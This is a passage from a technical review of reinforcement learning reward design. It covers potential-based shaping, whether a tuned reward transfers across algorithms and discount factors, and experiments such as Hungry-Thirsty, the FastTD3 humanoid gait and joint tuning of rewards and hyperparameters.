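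One can construct a reward of the first kind directly by setting the learner's discount factor to 0. The reward for each action in a given state is then its full expected return under the current policy, multiplied by the average of γᵗ over visits to that state. This makes the two updates match. But the reward already contains the long-run value of every action, which is most of what the algorithm was supposed to learn, and it is correct only for the current policy.

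The experiments mainly tested whether BARFI could cope with a bad r_aux. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole and the maximum score is 500, one r_aux rewarded the agent for copying a very poor policy. Adding it to the task reward gave a score of 9, while BARFI scored 476. When r_aux rewarded copying a good policy, simple addition did slightly better than BARFI, at 499 against 487. In a gridworld with a tempting bonus halfway to the goal, much like the rewards in the corridor, BARFI learned to turn the bonus into a penalty. These results support using BARFI to correct a bad r_aux, but they don't show whether the resulting mixture of rewards would work with another learning algorithm.

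### Adjusting the reward to the current policy

A learner also changes during training, so a reward that helps at the start may be useless later. *Informativeness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning* (Devidze, Kamalaruban and Singla, 2024) addresses this with a teacher that has the task reward and a target policy that does well on it. In each round, the teacher uses the learner's current policy to pick the most informative reward from an allowed set, and the learner updates its policy with that reward. The allowed set can exclude rewards that would make the target policy no longer optimal, or that are too complicated for a person to read.

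The most direct measure of informativeness is how good the learner's policy would be after one update with the reward. Calculating this requires running the learner for every candidate reward, so Devidze and colleagues derived a simpler measure that doesn't require knowing the learner's algorithm. It compares each action in each state with the learner's usual choice, and multiplies how much better the action is by how much more reward the candidate gives it. It gives more weight to states that both policies visit and to actions that the learner already tries.

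For example, suppose a state has two actions, and going right is better than going left by 1. The learner goes right with probability p, and the teacher is considering a reward of 1 for going right. Ignoring how often the policies visit the state, the informativeness of this reward is 2p²(1 − p)². That is 0.125 for an undecided learner (p = 0.5), 0.016 for one that rarely goes right (p = 0.1), and 0.0002 for one that almost always does (p = 0.99). If the teacher can reward only a few actions, it should choose them in states where the learner is undecided.

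Devidze and colleagues tested the adaptive method, which fits rewards to each learner's current policy, on two navigation tasks and report that it was effective. One task was set in a grid of rooms, and the other required the agent to collect a key. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, 2024) describes tests on single learners and on mixed groups whose members started with different policies. The comparison methods ignored the learner's current policy. The mixed groups did not test the method with different learning algorithms.

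The method needs a good target policy before training begins. It therefore suits teaching, including the educational games for people that Devidze and colleagues have in mind, but not tasks that nobody yet knows how to do well. A related problem arises with language models, where the best reward model for training one may not be the best for another.

### A defect or a missing label

If a reward is supposed to correct a particular learner's limits, its failure with another learner is not a defect, just as glasses are not defective because they blur the sight of someone they weren't made for. The reward only needs a label identifying the learner it is for. In the definition of overfitting, that label would fix D, the set of learners that count. A reward with an accurate label could then be overfit only to some of the learners listed on it.

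The label might have to be very specific. In Sorg's fishing task, it would need to include the exploration rate and, near the switch, the run length to within 1,000 steps. The label on a reward from Devidze's teacher covers one learner in one round.

Other results suggest that a reward doesn't always need to be fitted to every detail of the learner. Sorg and colleagues used Q-learning to swing up a two-jointed arm, with value estimates that ranged from coarse to fine. At every resolution, the best reward they found was roughly the height of the arm's tip minus 0.1.

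In another pair of experiments, the same planner had a model of the world that was wrong in one place. One environment had a dark room where the planner couldn't tell two locations apart, and the other had a fan that blew it away from the food. The designed reward penalized visits to places where the model had made errors. In the environment with the fan, the planner earned 78 worms per 1,000 steps with the reward tuned for the dark room, 81 with the reward tuned for the fan, and 34 with the task reward. A label such as "for planners whose model is wrong in places" would cover both cases, and a later designer would know from it to remove the penalty once the model is accurate.

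Opponents of this view reply that people replace learners but keep rewards. An engineer who buys more computing power may double the planning depth without looking at the reward file. A label stating which learner the reward was tuned for helps only if somebody reads it and knows what to do when it no longer applies.

Supporters of fitting can answer that the reward should be replaced whenever the learner is. The optimal reward problem keeps the designer's score F separate from the reward, so the designer can always use F to fit a new one. This is reasonable when F is easy to compute and training takes few resources. In Hungry-Thirsty, fitting the reward took 3,240 lifetimes of 75,000 steps, or 243 million steps, not counting repetition over environments and settings. That much training is practical in a gridworld, but far less so for a physical robot or a large language model.

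This view also requires somebody to have written F down. In trial-and-error tuning, F may be only the designer's impression of the behaviour. The fitted reward is then the only written account of the task, and the next learner is trained on a reward that still includes corrections made for the old one.

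## The view that guidance is safe when it cannot change the best behaviour

One kind of correction can stay in a reward when the learner changes, because it doesn't alter which policy is best. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described it in 1999. They were concerned about agents that collect a bonus for progress without ever reaching their goal, such as a simulated cyclist who rides in circles.

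Their method starts from a potential function Φ, which gives every state a number, usually higher for states closer to the goal. On top of the task reward, a move from state s to state s′ then earns

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

*Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues, 2025) restates the theorem that, for any bounded Φ, the best policy under the task reward plus F is also the best policy under the task reward alone. On this view, a designer can tune Φ by trial and error for one algorithm and then reuse the reward with another. A poor Φ may slow the second algorithm's learning, but it cannot make the wrong behaviour optimal.

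### Why the added rewards cancel

Suppose an agent passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_T. The discounted sum of the added rewards is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁), which the second subtracts. The second adds γ²Φ(s₂), which the third subtracts. Every term cancels except those for the first and last states, which leaves γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

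The first of these terms disappears if the path goes on forever, because γᵀ shrinks to zero, or if the path ends in a state where Φ is zero. The total is then −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy's return from s₀ therefore changes by the same amount, so the shaping preserves the whole ranking of policies, not just the best one. This makes the guarantee useful even to a learner that never gets close to the best policy, because whichever of two mediocre policies has the higher shaped return also has the higher task return.

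Ng and his colleagues also proved that this is the only safe form if the designer assumes nothing about the task reward or how the environment responds to actions, as Müller and Kudenko (2025) explain in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. Any other added reward changes the best policy for at least one combination of environment and task.

A designer who knows the environment can use more kinds of guidance without changing the best policy. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) describes all the changes that preserve the best policies in a given environment, and potential-based shaping is only one kind. For example, in the corridor at γ = 0.99, a penalty of 1 for every step away from the goal would leave the best policy unchanged. No potential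 function produces that penalty, and it might change the best policy in a maze where the only route begins with a step away from the goal.

### The corridor with a potential function

The rewards for entering cells A and B led a far-sighted walker to shuttle between them. Suppose the designer replaces those rewards with potential-based ones, setting Φ to 0 at the start, 2 in A, 5 in B, and 0 at the exit and the goal. At γ = 0.99, the added rewards are as follows.

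| Move | Original payment | Potential-based reward |
|---|---|---|
| Start to A | 2 | 1.98 |
| A to B | 3 | 2.95 |
| B to A | 2 | −3.02 |
| A to start | 0 | −2 |
| B to goal | 0 | −5 |

The reward for moving forward is almost the same as before, but the penalty for moving back is now slightly larger than the reward for moving forward. A round trip from B to A and back is worth −3.02 + 0.99 × 2.95, or about −0.1. Shuttling forever from B is worth −5, while stepping to the goal is worth 10 − 5 = 5. The difference is 10, the same as it would be without shaping.

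The walker that looks only one step ahead also reaches the goal. It prefers A to the exit (1.98 versus 1), then B to the start (2.95 versus −2), then the goal to A (5 versus −3.02). The same reward now works for both learners, which previously needed different ones.

This success still depends on the choice of Φ. If Φ were 0.5 in A, entering A would give a reward of about 0.5 and the one-step walker would take the exit, while the far-sighted walker would still go to the goal.

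The guarantee also depends on which discount factor the designer uses in the shaping formula. With γ = 0.2, the best policy under the original reward is to take the exit, and shaping with γ = 0.2 preserves that policy. The original guidance rewards helped this learner by changing its best policy, which no potential-based reward can do. To get both the help and the guarantee, the designer has to treat γ = 0.99 as part of the task and shortsightedness as a limitation of the learner.

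### Shaping as a choice of starting values

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, studied Q-learning with the estimates, written Q(s, a), kept in a table. Wiewiora proved that a learner trained with F behaves like one trained without F but with each starting estimate raised by Φ(s).

On the walker's first move, from the start to A, the shaped learner receives 1.98. If all its estimates are zero, it adds nothing for future reward and moves its estimate for that move towards 1.98. The other learner receives nothing, but its estimates for A start at 2, which is 1.98 when discounted by one step, so it makes the same correction. Wiewiora showed by induction that the corrections stay equal as long as the two learners have the same experiences.

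They also choose actions in the same way. The two tables differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state. The usual rules for choosing actions depend only on the differences between those actions' estimates. These rules include picking the action with the highest estimate, doing so with occasional random moves, and picking actions with higher estimates with higher probability.

This result explains both the guarantee and its limits. With enough exploration and a suitably falling learning rate, Q-learning reaches the right estimates from any starting values, so shaping cannot change where it ends up. But starting values can greatly affect how long learning takes. Wiewiora cites earlier work showing that, in tasks with a goal to reach, the time needed to find the goal even once can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions if the estimates start too low. With optimistic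 estimates in an environment without randomness, the growth is only polynomial. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) concludes more generally that a bad Φ can slow learning without limit, even though the best policy stays the same.

*Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) calls the conditions for this equivalence unrealistically strict, because both learners must see the same sequence of samples. This requirement matters less than it seems to when values are stored in a table, since learners with identical action probabilities will on average collect the same kind of data. A neural network is a harder case because it has no separate entries to set, and an update for one state changes the estimates for others.

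### Scale and offset

Müller and Kudenko worked out when a shaped reward guides Q-learning in the right direction. If all estimates start at the same value Q₀, the first time the learner tries an action, it raises that action's estimate if the reward is more than (1 − γ)Q₀ and lowers it if the reward is less. Ideally, moves towards the goal would raise the estimate and all other moves would lower it.

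This can fail even when Φ is a perfect guide. Suppose the goal is 48 steps from the start, Φ rises evenly from 0 to 1 over those steps, and γ is 0.95. Halfway there, a step forward earns −0.005, standing still earns −0.025 and a step back earns −0.045. These rewards rank the actions correctly, but all three are negative. If Q₀ is 0, the learner lowers every estimate and has to try all the actions to find the best one. If Q₀ is −1, all three rewards are above the threshold of −0.05, so the learner raises every estimate. It may then repeat whichever action it tried first, even a step back.

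Müller and Kudenko corrected the threshold by adding a constant to Φ everywhere except in end states, and used a potential that grows exponentially so that small steps forward would count. They tested this on a gridworld with starting values of −1, 0 and 1. When the only reward was for reaching the goal, each constant led to the best policy within 250,000 steps only with the starting value it was designed for. The shaping left the best policy unchanged in every case, so a potential-based reward can be valid and still be overfit to the learner's starting values.

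The offset also mattered for DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network. In Cart Pole, which gives a reward of 1 per step, agents learned faster with shaping than without it when the offset was zero or negative. With a positive offset, they scored close to zero. In Mountain Car, where every step gives a reward of -1, agents solved the task reliably only with an offset of 0 or 1. The formula predicts this difference in sign, because the offset has to compensate for both the constant reward per step and the starting values.

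The scale of the potential also matters. Adamczyk and colleagues used the learner's current estimate of a state's value as the potential, multiplied by a constant η. Their proof that learning converges requires η to be below (1 − γ)/(1 + γ), which is about 0.005 at γ = 0.99. They had to find a useful value by trial and error. In tests on 40 Atari games, they tried values from 0.5 to 10 and got the best overall results at about 2, far above the range the proof covers. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) reviews twelve families of methods that adapt rewards during training, and lists how the speed of adaptation relates to the learner's stability as an open problem.

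### Where an episode ends

The cancellation leaves a term γᵀΦ(s_T) at the end of the path, and this term can change the best policy if Φ isn't zero there. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two end states. The first gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10, while the second gives no reward and has a potential of 1,000. With shaping, entering the first is worth 100 + 10γ and entering the second is worth 1,000γ, so the second is the better choice whenever γ is above about 0.1.

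Grześ's remedy is to set Φ to zero wherever an episode stops, including at a step limit. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026) instead keeps the usual Φ at a step limit, because the task itself has not ended. With a limit of 324 steps and γ = 0.99, the term left over is at most 4% of the largest potential. With a limit of 20 steps it could be 82%, which is too much to ignore.

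Setting Φ to zero at end states gives the agent a bonus for ending the episode, even by dying, when the other potentials are negative. Khabibullaev and Dandekar trained PPO agents to cross a small grid with a line of lava and a single gap. Entering the lava ended the episode with no task reward. One of their potentials was minus the straight-line distance to the goal, scaled to be −1 at the start. Halfway across, a step into the lava raises the potential from −0.5 to 0 and earns 0.5, while the best ordinary step earns about 0.12. Over a whole episode, the shaping adds the same amount for dying as for reaching the goal, so dying is never the best policy. But early in training, this potential more than doubled the number of deaths in lava.

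The straight-line potential also gave no detectable gain in learning speed over the unshaped reward. A potential based on the shortest path around the lava did speed up learning, although both potentials have the same guarantee. The form of the reward also mattered, since none of the agents learned the task in 20 runs with a bonus for getting closer and no penalty for moving away.

Even the shortest-path potential sometimes failed. On a similar grid with a wall in place of the lava, some agents that could see only a 5 × 5 area got stuck in loops and never learned. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected the cause was the small reward that a negative potential gives for standing still. At γ = 0.99, an agent standing still at the starting distance gets 0.01 per step, or 3.24 over a full episode before discounting, while the task reward is at most about 1. Discounting cancels this over the whole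 episode, but PPO learns from shorter stretches and, in this setup, from rescaled rewards. But shifting the potential so that standing still was slightly penalised didn't stop the loops, so this reward alone cannot explain them.

### Changing the discount factor

The formula for F contains γ, and the cancellation works only if the learner discounts by the same γ. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 0.5 for every step it stays in a state, and leaving takes it to an end state with no reward, so it should stay. The designer tunes the shaping with γ = 0.9 and sets Φ to 10 in the first state and 0 in the end state.

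Staying for a step then adds 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1, so the agent receives −0.5 per step in total. Leaving adds −10. At γ = 0.9, staying forever is worth −0.5/0.1 = −5, so staying is still better than leaving. If somebody raises the learner's discount factor to 0.99 and keeps the old reward, the task rewards are worth 50 and the added rewards −100. Staying is then worth −50, which is worse than the −10 for leaving.

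| Learner's γ | γ used in the shaping | Staying | Leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | −5 | −10 |
| 0.99 | 0.9 | −50 | −10 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 40 | −10 |

The best policy changes once the learner's γ passes 0.95. More generally, if the state pays r per step, the designer used γ₁ and the learner uses γ₂, staying wins as long as

r > (γ₂ − γ₁)Φ

A smaller potential therefore allows a larger change in γ. With Φ = 5 in the paying state, staying would still be the best choice at γ = 0.99. Reducing γ can cause the opposite error, making an agent stay in a state it should leave.

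This fault is easy to repair if the designer kept Φ, because the training code can recalculate F whenever γ changes. It is much harder to notice if the reward file contains only the final reward values. Changing γ without recalculating F can also be useful. In the corridor, shaping calculated with γ = 0.99 leads a learner with γ = 0.2 to the goal, which shaping calculated with γ = 0.2 cannot do. But it does so by changing the learner's best policy, so the theorem's guarantee no longer applies.

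### Rewards inferred from behaviour

The problem is worse when the reward is inferred from observed behaviour, as in inverse reinforcement learning. Because potential-based shaping doesn't change the best behaviour, even unlimited observations of an optimal agent cannot show whether its reward includes shaping, or how much. Skalse and colleagues prove that the same is true of two common models of imperfect agents, which choose better actions with higher probability.

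Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider using an inferred reward with a new discount factor. They show that if the agent's actions affect what happens next, even a tiny change in the discount factor means that some of the rewards that fit the observations are as far apart as the STARC distance allows under the new discount factor.

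Their example is an agent that can go straight to its destination or make a detour through another state. Suppose the observed agent has a discount factor of γ = 0.9, and we add 900 to the reward for the first leg of the detour and subtract 1,000 from the second. The second leg comes one step later, so its change is multiplied by γ. At γ = 0.9 the two changes cancel and the behaviour stays the same. At γ = 0.91 they add up to 900 − 910 = −10, which makes a detour that was better by 5 look worse. With larger numbers, a smaller change in γ would have the same effect.

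These are worst cases. The observations don't limit the size of the hidden shaping, but an inference method that is biased toward small rewards would probably avoid the most extreme cases. A designer who wrote Φ knows its size and can use the inequality above to check how much change it tolerates. The theorems rule out a general guarantee but don't show how often inferred rewards fail in practice.

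Potential-based shaping still preserves the best behaviour when the environment's response to actions changes, provided the training code calculates the shaping from the moves the agent makes, because the sum along a path doesn't depend on what caused each move. But observed behaviour doesn't determine how the reward is divided among an action's possible results, since only the average affects which action is best. If the likelihood of those results changes, the average can change too, which can change the best action.

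Skalse and Abate illustrate this with a slippery grid, where an agent that tries to go right moves right, up-right or down-right with equal probability. One reward function might give 1 for each of these moves, and another might give −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal move. Both average 1, so they lead to the same behaviour. On a grid that isn't slippery, an agent that tries to go right always moves straight right, so it gets 1 under the first reward function and −1 under the second.

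Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. If an action has different effects in the new environment, then for any average value one chooses, some reward that fits the old behaviour gives the action that value there. The result applies to rewards that depend on where an action leads, as potential-based rewards do. It also limits Ng and Russell's claim that a reward is the most transferable definition of a task, because a reward inferred in one environment may fit the behaviour there perfectly and still favour the wrong actions in another.

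## What is lost when the algorithm or its settings change

The guarantees for potential-based shaping concern the best policy, which stays the same when a designer replaces PPO with SAC. The policy that training actually produces may not. As explained earlier, a test for overfitting needs at least two rewards and two learners. Suppose the four combinations get these scores on the task metric:

| | Learner A | Learner B | Average |
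|---|---|---|---|
| Reward 1 | 90 | 40 | 65 |
| Reward 2 | 60 | 85 | 72.5 |

Averaged over both learners, reward 2 is better by 7.5 points. This average hides two large and opposite differences, because reward 1 is better by 30 with learner A and worse by 45 with learner B. The gap between those differences, 30 − (−45) = 75, is the interaction, which measures how far the effect of the reward depends on the learner. A designer who tuned with A would pick reward 1, then switch to B and score 40 when 85 was available. Under the definition of overfitting, reward 1 is overfit to A if A makes up less than 60% of the learners that count. (At exactly 60%, both rewards average 70.)

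The choice of reward can also determine which algorithm scores higher. Algorithm A beats algorithm B by 50 points with reward 1 but loses by 25 with reward 2. If each is trained with the reward that suits it, A wins by 5.

An interaction doesn't always reverse the ranking of the rewards, and it does harm only when it does. If B had scored 45 with reward 1 and 30 with reward 2, the interaction would be 30 − 15 = 15, but both learners would do better with reward 1, by the same factor of 1.5. A designer who switched learners would lose nothing by keeping reward 1.

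### Thousands of rewards in one gridworld

Booth and colleagues, whose survey found that nearly all practitioners tune rewards by trial and error, compiled a much larger table of this kind. They used a version of Hungry-Thirsty with 200-step episodes. A reward in this gridworld consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. The researchers chose each number from nine values between −1 and 1 and dropped the combinations that obviously favoured staying at the water, which left 5,196 rewards. They trained Q-learning agents on each reward for 2,000 episodes, ten times, at three discount factors and two learning rates. They scored each reward by the total number of steps without hunger during training.

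The resulting rankings were compared using Kendall's rank correlation. Ties aside, this is the share of pairs of rewards that two learners rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The results below include a second experiment, on 107 rewards and four algorithms.

| Learners compared | Correlation | Pairs in the same order |
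|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.8 | 0.07 | 54% |
| γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.5 | 0.04 | 52% |
| γ = 0.8 and γ = 0.5 | 0.12 | 56% |
| Learning rates 0.25 and 0.05 | 0.11 | 56% |
| PPO and A2C | 0.25 | 63% |
| PPO and Q-learning | 0.13 | 57% |
| A2C and DDQN | −0.01 | 50% |
| PPO and DDQN | −0.04 | 48% |
| DDQN and Q-learning | −0.06 | 47% |
| A2C and Q-learning | −0.08 | 46% |

A reward that did better than another at γ = 0.99 is thus only slightly more likely than the other to do better at γ = 0.8.

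One reward gave 0.1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 at all other times. In 1,000 further runs at each setting, the agent averaged about 94,000 steps without hunger at γ = 0.8 and about 13,000 at γ = 0.99. The reward is close to the task metric minus a constant, so it encourages roughly the right behaviour. The poorer result at γ = 0.99 may come from the starting value estimates. If these are zero, a learner that gets −1 at nearly every step has to lower them towards −1/(1 − γ), which is −5 at γ = 0.8 and −100 at γ = 0.99. Until then, actions it has tried less often have higher estimates, so it keeps exploring.

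The top of the ranking changed too. At γ = 0.99, the best reward gave 0.5 for every step without hunger and −0.05 for every other step, regardless of thirst, which is the task metric rescaled and shifted. At γ = 0.5, the best reward depended on thirst, giving 1 to an agent that was fed and not thirsty but 0 to one that was fed and thirsty. Booth and colleagues tested the best reward for one setting against the top three from another, again with 1,000 runs each, and the setting's own best reward did significantly better in 16 of 18 tests. So the reversals near the top are mostly real, although with that many runs even a small gap can be statistically significant.

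The correlations over all 5,196 rewards probably overstate the problem. Many rewards picked from a grid of numbers hardly work with any learner, and their ranking is mostly chance. A designer cares about the ranking of the few that work. The correlations also lack a baseline, which would be the agreement between two sets of runs with the same learner and different seeds. That agreement would also be below 1.

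### Four algorithms and 107 rewards

The second experiment used better rewards. Training a neural network took 3 to 11 minutes per agent, too long to test thousands of rewards, so Booth and colleagues used 107 that experts had written by hand. They kept only rewards whose best policy was right in at least the easy layouts of the grid. Besides Q-learning and PPO, they trained agents with DDQN (double deep Q-network, a version of Q-learning with a neural network and a correction for overestimated values) and A2C (advantage actor-critic, a simpler on-policy relative of PPO). Each run lasted 5,000 episodes, or a million steps.

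The widest gap came from a reward with these values:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.1 | 0.2 |
| Not hungry | 0.5 | 1 |

DDQN scored 232,055 with this reward function, or about 46 steps without hunger per episode. A2C scored 107, or about one such step every 47 episodes. A plausible reason is that an agent can stay at the water and collect almost 0.2 reward per step by drinking whenever it gets thirsty. An on-policy learner that settles there collects hardly any data about food, while DDQN can keep learning from the few meals it has had.

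Booth and colleagues chose this case because its gap was the largest, so some of the gap was likely luck. When they ran it another 30 times, DDQN averaged about 139,000 and A2C about 15,000. A ratio of nine to one is still a severe loss, but it is much smaller than the original ratio of more than 2,000 to one.

Of the 107 rewards, the task metric itself (1 for a step without hunger and 0 otherwise) worked best with both PPO and A2C, although most of the people who wrote the others were trying to make learning easier. This supports the advice to reward only the task, at least where an agent can find food by wandering around a small grid. The best reward differed within each of the other five pairs of algorithms.

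Related algorithms didn't reliably produce similar rankings. PPO and A2C, which are closely related, had the highest correlation, but DDQN and Q-learning are also closely related and their rankings were no more similar than would be expected by chance. A designer therefore can't assume that a reward will carry over from one algorithm to another just because the two are related.

Booth and colleagues treat the low correlations as evidence that the rankings are unrelated, even where the p-value is high. A high p-value means only that the data are compatible with a correlation of zero. With 107 rewards, the margin of error is roughly ±0.15, so the true correlation between PPO and DDQN could be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.1. That range rules out the close agreement a designer would need to reuse a reward with confidence, but it leaves open whether the two rankings agree slightly or not at all.

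The score also counts every episode of training, so it mixes how well an agent ends up behaving with how soon it learns. Suppose two rewards lead to the same final policy in a run of 5,000 episodes, one after 500 episodes and the other after 2,500. The first scores 1.8 times as high because it has 4,500 good episodes rather than 2,500, but a designer who deploys only the finished policy would see no difference. Some of the reversals may therefore be changes in learning speed, which a larger training budget could erase. The score of 107 isn't one of these, because the A2C agents in those ten runs had hardly learned to eat.

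This evidence all comes from one small domain, Hungry-Thirsty. Its rewards could depend only on hunger and thirst, not on the agent's location, which leaves less room for overfitting than a robot reward with twenty terms. However, agents in Hungry-Thirsty can easily get stuck in suboptimal behavior, which isn't true of every task. The experiment therefore shows that large reversals happen among sensible rewards and ordinary algorithms, but its correlations are a poor guide to how common those reversals are elsewhere.

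### What thirty experts did

The 107 rewards came from a user study in which Booth and colleagues gave 30 people with reinforcement learning experience, mostly PhD students, an hour to train the best agent they could. Participants chose the reward, the algorithm and its settings, and those whose agents finished in the top ten earned a $10 bonus. Each tried about four different rewards. All the available algorithms could learn from the task metric alone, but 97% of participants added guidance anyway.

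The invalid rewards mentioned earlier came from this study, in which 16 of the 30 submitted rewards failed in at least one layout, although 25 were valid when food and water were in adjacent corners. One participant's reward gave 0.5 for being hungry but not thirsty, 1 for being neither, and −0.05 for being both. Each step of eating earns 0.5 more than waiting at the water, and a visit to the food lasts about ten steps before thirst returns, for a gain of about 5. The agent then has to walk back thirsty, and each step of that walk earns 0.55 less than waiting. If the water is three steps away, the walk loses 1.65 and the trip is worth making. If it is nine steps away, the walk loses 4.95, which cancels nearly all of the gain, and on most trips the agent gets thirsty before it reaches the food, so the best policy is to stay at the water and never eat.

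Most participants (83%) said at some point that they were rating how good each state was, and only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. Many of the invalid rewards came from rating states without considering that total. For example, an agent that gets a fairly good reward at every step for being hungry but not thirsty may have no reason to leave that state, even though "fairly good" is a natural rating for it.

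To test for overfitting, Booth and colleagues took the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easy layouts. They retrained all of each person's rewards with standard versions of DDQN, PPO and A2C. A submitted reward counted as overfit if any of the person's earlier rewards beat it by at least 20,000, or four steps without hunger per episode, with any one of the three algorithms. Fifteen of the 22 submitted rewards (68%) counted as overfit. One participant had tried a reward that scored 138,092 with DDQN, but submitted a version with numbers up to 150 times as large, which scored 1,031.

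This test is too easy to meet. It doesn't require the submitted reward to be the better one with the participant's own algorithm and settings, so people who chose badly also meet it. Someone who tried four rewards and submitted one at random would miss the best one 75% of the time even if all three algorithms ranked the four identically, and more often if the algorithms disagreed. The 68% rate is therefore weak evidence that experts fit their rewards to their learning algorithms. The finding about invalid rewards is much firmer, because it comes from solving each layout and doesn't depend on a threshold.

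### Swapping rewards between algorithms on a humanoid robot

A clearer case of a reversal comes from robotics, though with less data. PPO has long been the usual choice for training walking robots in simulation, so designers have tuned many of the standard rewards with it. *FastTD3* (Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues, 2025) introduced a version of TD3 that learns from thousands of simulated robots at once. The researchers used it to train Unitree's G1 humanoid robot to walk, with a reward tuned for PPO. PPO had learned a natural gait from this reward, but FastTD3 learned one with abrupt arm movements that the researchers considered unfit for a real robot.

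They then tuned the reward for FastTD3 by strengthening its penalty terms, and FastTD3 learned a smoother gait. When they trained PPO on the new reward, it learned slowly and ended up walking too slowly to be useful. This gives all four combinations:

| | PPO | FastTD3 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward tuned for PPO | natural walk | abrupt arm movements |
| Reward tuned for FastTD3 | slow walk | smooth walk |

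Each reward worked with the algorithm its designers had tuned it for and failed with the other, so a weak algorithm can't explain either failure.

Seo and colleagues show the gaits in pictures and describe them, but they don't score gait quality or report how many training runs produced each gait. They also don't show whether a third reward, perhaps with penalties between the two, would have suited both algorithms. The stronger penalties are a plausible cause, since a learner that moves cautiously to avoid them may settle for a slow walk, but the experiment doesn't isolate which penalty mattered.

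The swap also shows that return can be a misleading way to judge algorithms. Apart from this test and the trials on a real robot, the paper's experiments use the reward tuned for PPO. FastTD3 collects that reward faster than PPO on several walking tasks, but the G1 gait it learned with that reward was unsuitable for a real robot. A designer looking only at the learning curves would have concluded that the reward had transferred perfectly.

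In a later paper, *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues, 2025), an overlapping team tried to avoid retuning by replacing the usual 20 or more reward terms with fewer than ten. The terms reward the robot for following the commanded speed, lifting its feet and staying upright, and penalize faults such as crossed feet and jerky actions. The team reports that these terms work for two robots and three algorithms: PPO, FastTD3, and FastSAC, a version of SAC built along the same lines as FastTD3. The two off-policy algorithms, FastTD3 and FastSAC, learned to follow speed commands within 15 minutes. PPO took longer and had trouble when the simulation pushed the robot every one to three seconds.

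The shorter reward worked with two algorithms, judged by how well the robots followed commands. But the algorithms are closely related, and the paper has no swap test to show whether each could do better with its own reward. The paper also aimed for a "nearly identical" set of rewards across algorithms and robots, which leaves room for some adjustment.

Other changes make it hard to credit the reward alone. The original FastTD3, for example, capped the random variation in its actions at 0.4, and the later version lowered the cap to 0.05. The penalties also start small and grow as the robot stays up longer. An algorithm that takes longer to learn to balance therefore gets lighter penalties for longer, so two algorithms with the same reward file don't receive the same rewards during training. This adjustment may be part of why one file works for several algorithms.

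### Tuning rewards and settings together

Even with a fixed algorithm, the best reward function can depend on settings such as the learning rate. Dierkes, Hoos and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape*, mapped this dependence for PPO on LunarLander, where the task is to land a probe as quickly as possible. For each map, they tested 100 values of one setting with 100 values of one reward weight, and averaged each of the 10,000 combinations over ten training runs.

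How much the best weight depended on PPO's settings varied greatly between reward terms. The best weight on the probe's distance from the landing pad changed a lot, and the region where training succeeded had an irregular shape, with sharp edges in places. The best weight on the probe's speed changed less. The best weight on its tilt was close to zero almost everywhere, so a designer could have set it once and left it alone. Some ranges of reward weights gave poor results at every value of the setting, so a designer using those weights could not have succeeded by tuning the learner.

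Dierkes and colleagues then ran automated searches over reward weights alone, settings alone, and both together. For Humanoid, a simulated robot that should travel as far as possible, the median distances were as follows.

| What the search tuned | SAC | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (default values) | 3,273 | 4,196 |
| Reward weights only | 5,284 | 4,464 |
| Settings only | 4,881 | 4,826 |
| Both | 6,033 | 5,433 |

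Tuning the reward and the settings together gave the best result with each algorithm, and the paper recommends it as standard practice. That result alone doesn't show that rewards and settings depend on each other, because tuning both would beat tuning either one even if they were independent. In that case, the separate gains would add up to the joint gain. For SAC, tuning the reward gained 2,011 and tuning the settings gained 1,608, a total of 3,619, but the joint search gained 2,760. For PPO, the separate gains total 898, and the joint search gained 1,237. Neither total matches, but the joint search also found new rewards and settings instead of combining the ones from the separate searches. The LunarLander maps are better evidence of dependence because they hold everything else fixed.

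In the table, PPO gets 923 further than SAC with the default reward and settings. When each algorithm keeps its default settings but gets its own tuned reward weights, SAC gets 820 further than PPO. Tuning added 2,011 to SAC's distance and only 268 to PPO's. For SAC, the search also tuned the overall scale of the reward, which affects how much that algorithm explores. A researcher who compared the two only on the default reward would have recommended PPO, even though SAC gains more from tuning and does better on this task with tuned weights.

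In the other environments, tuning both the reward and the settings improved less on tuning just one of them, and sometimes not at all. In Ant, a simulated four-legged walker, PPO travelled 8,111 with tuned settings and 8,049 with both tuned. Tuning only the reward gave 6,706, slightly below the default of 6,785. In LunarLander, SAC's landing time fell from 208 to 175 with a tuned reward and to 177 with both tuned. PPO's fell from 273 to 265 with tuned settings and to 234 with both tuned, but rose to 287 with only the reward tuned. According to the paper, the default values already mostly solve these two environments, which left less room for improvement. In a task where a robot arm wipes dirt off a table, tuning the settings raised SAC's score from 101 to 132 out of a possible 142, and tuning the reward as well raised it to 136.

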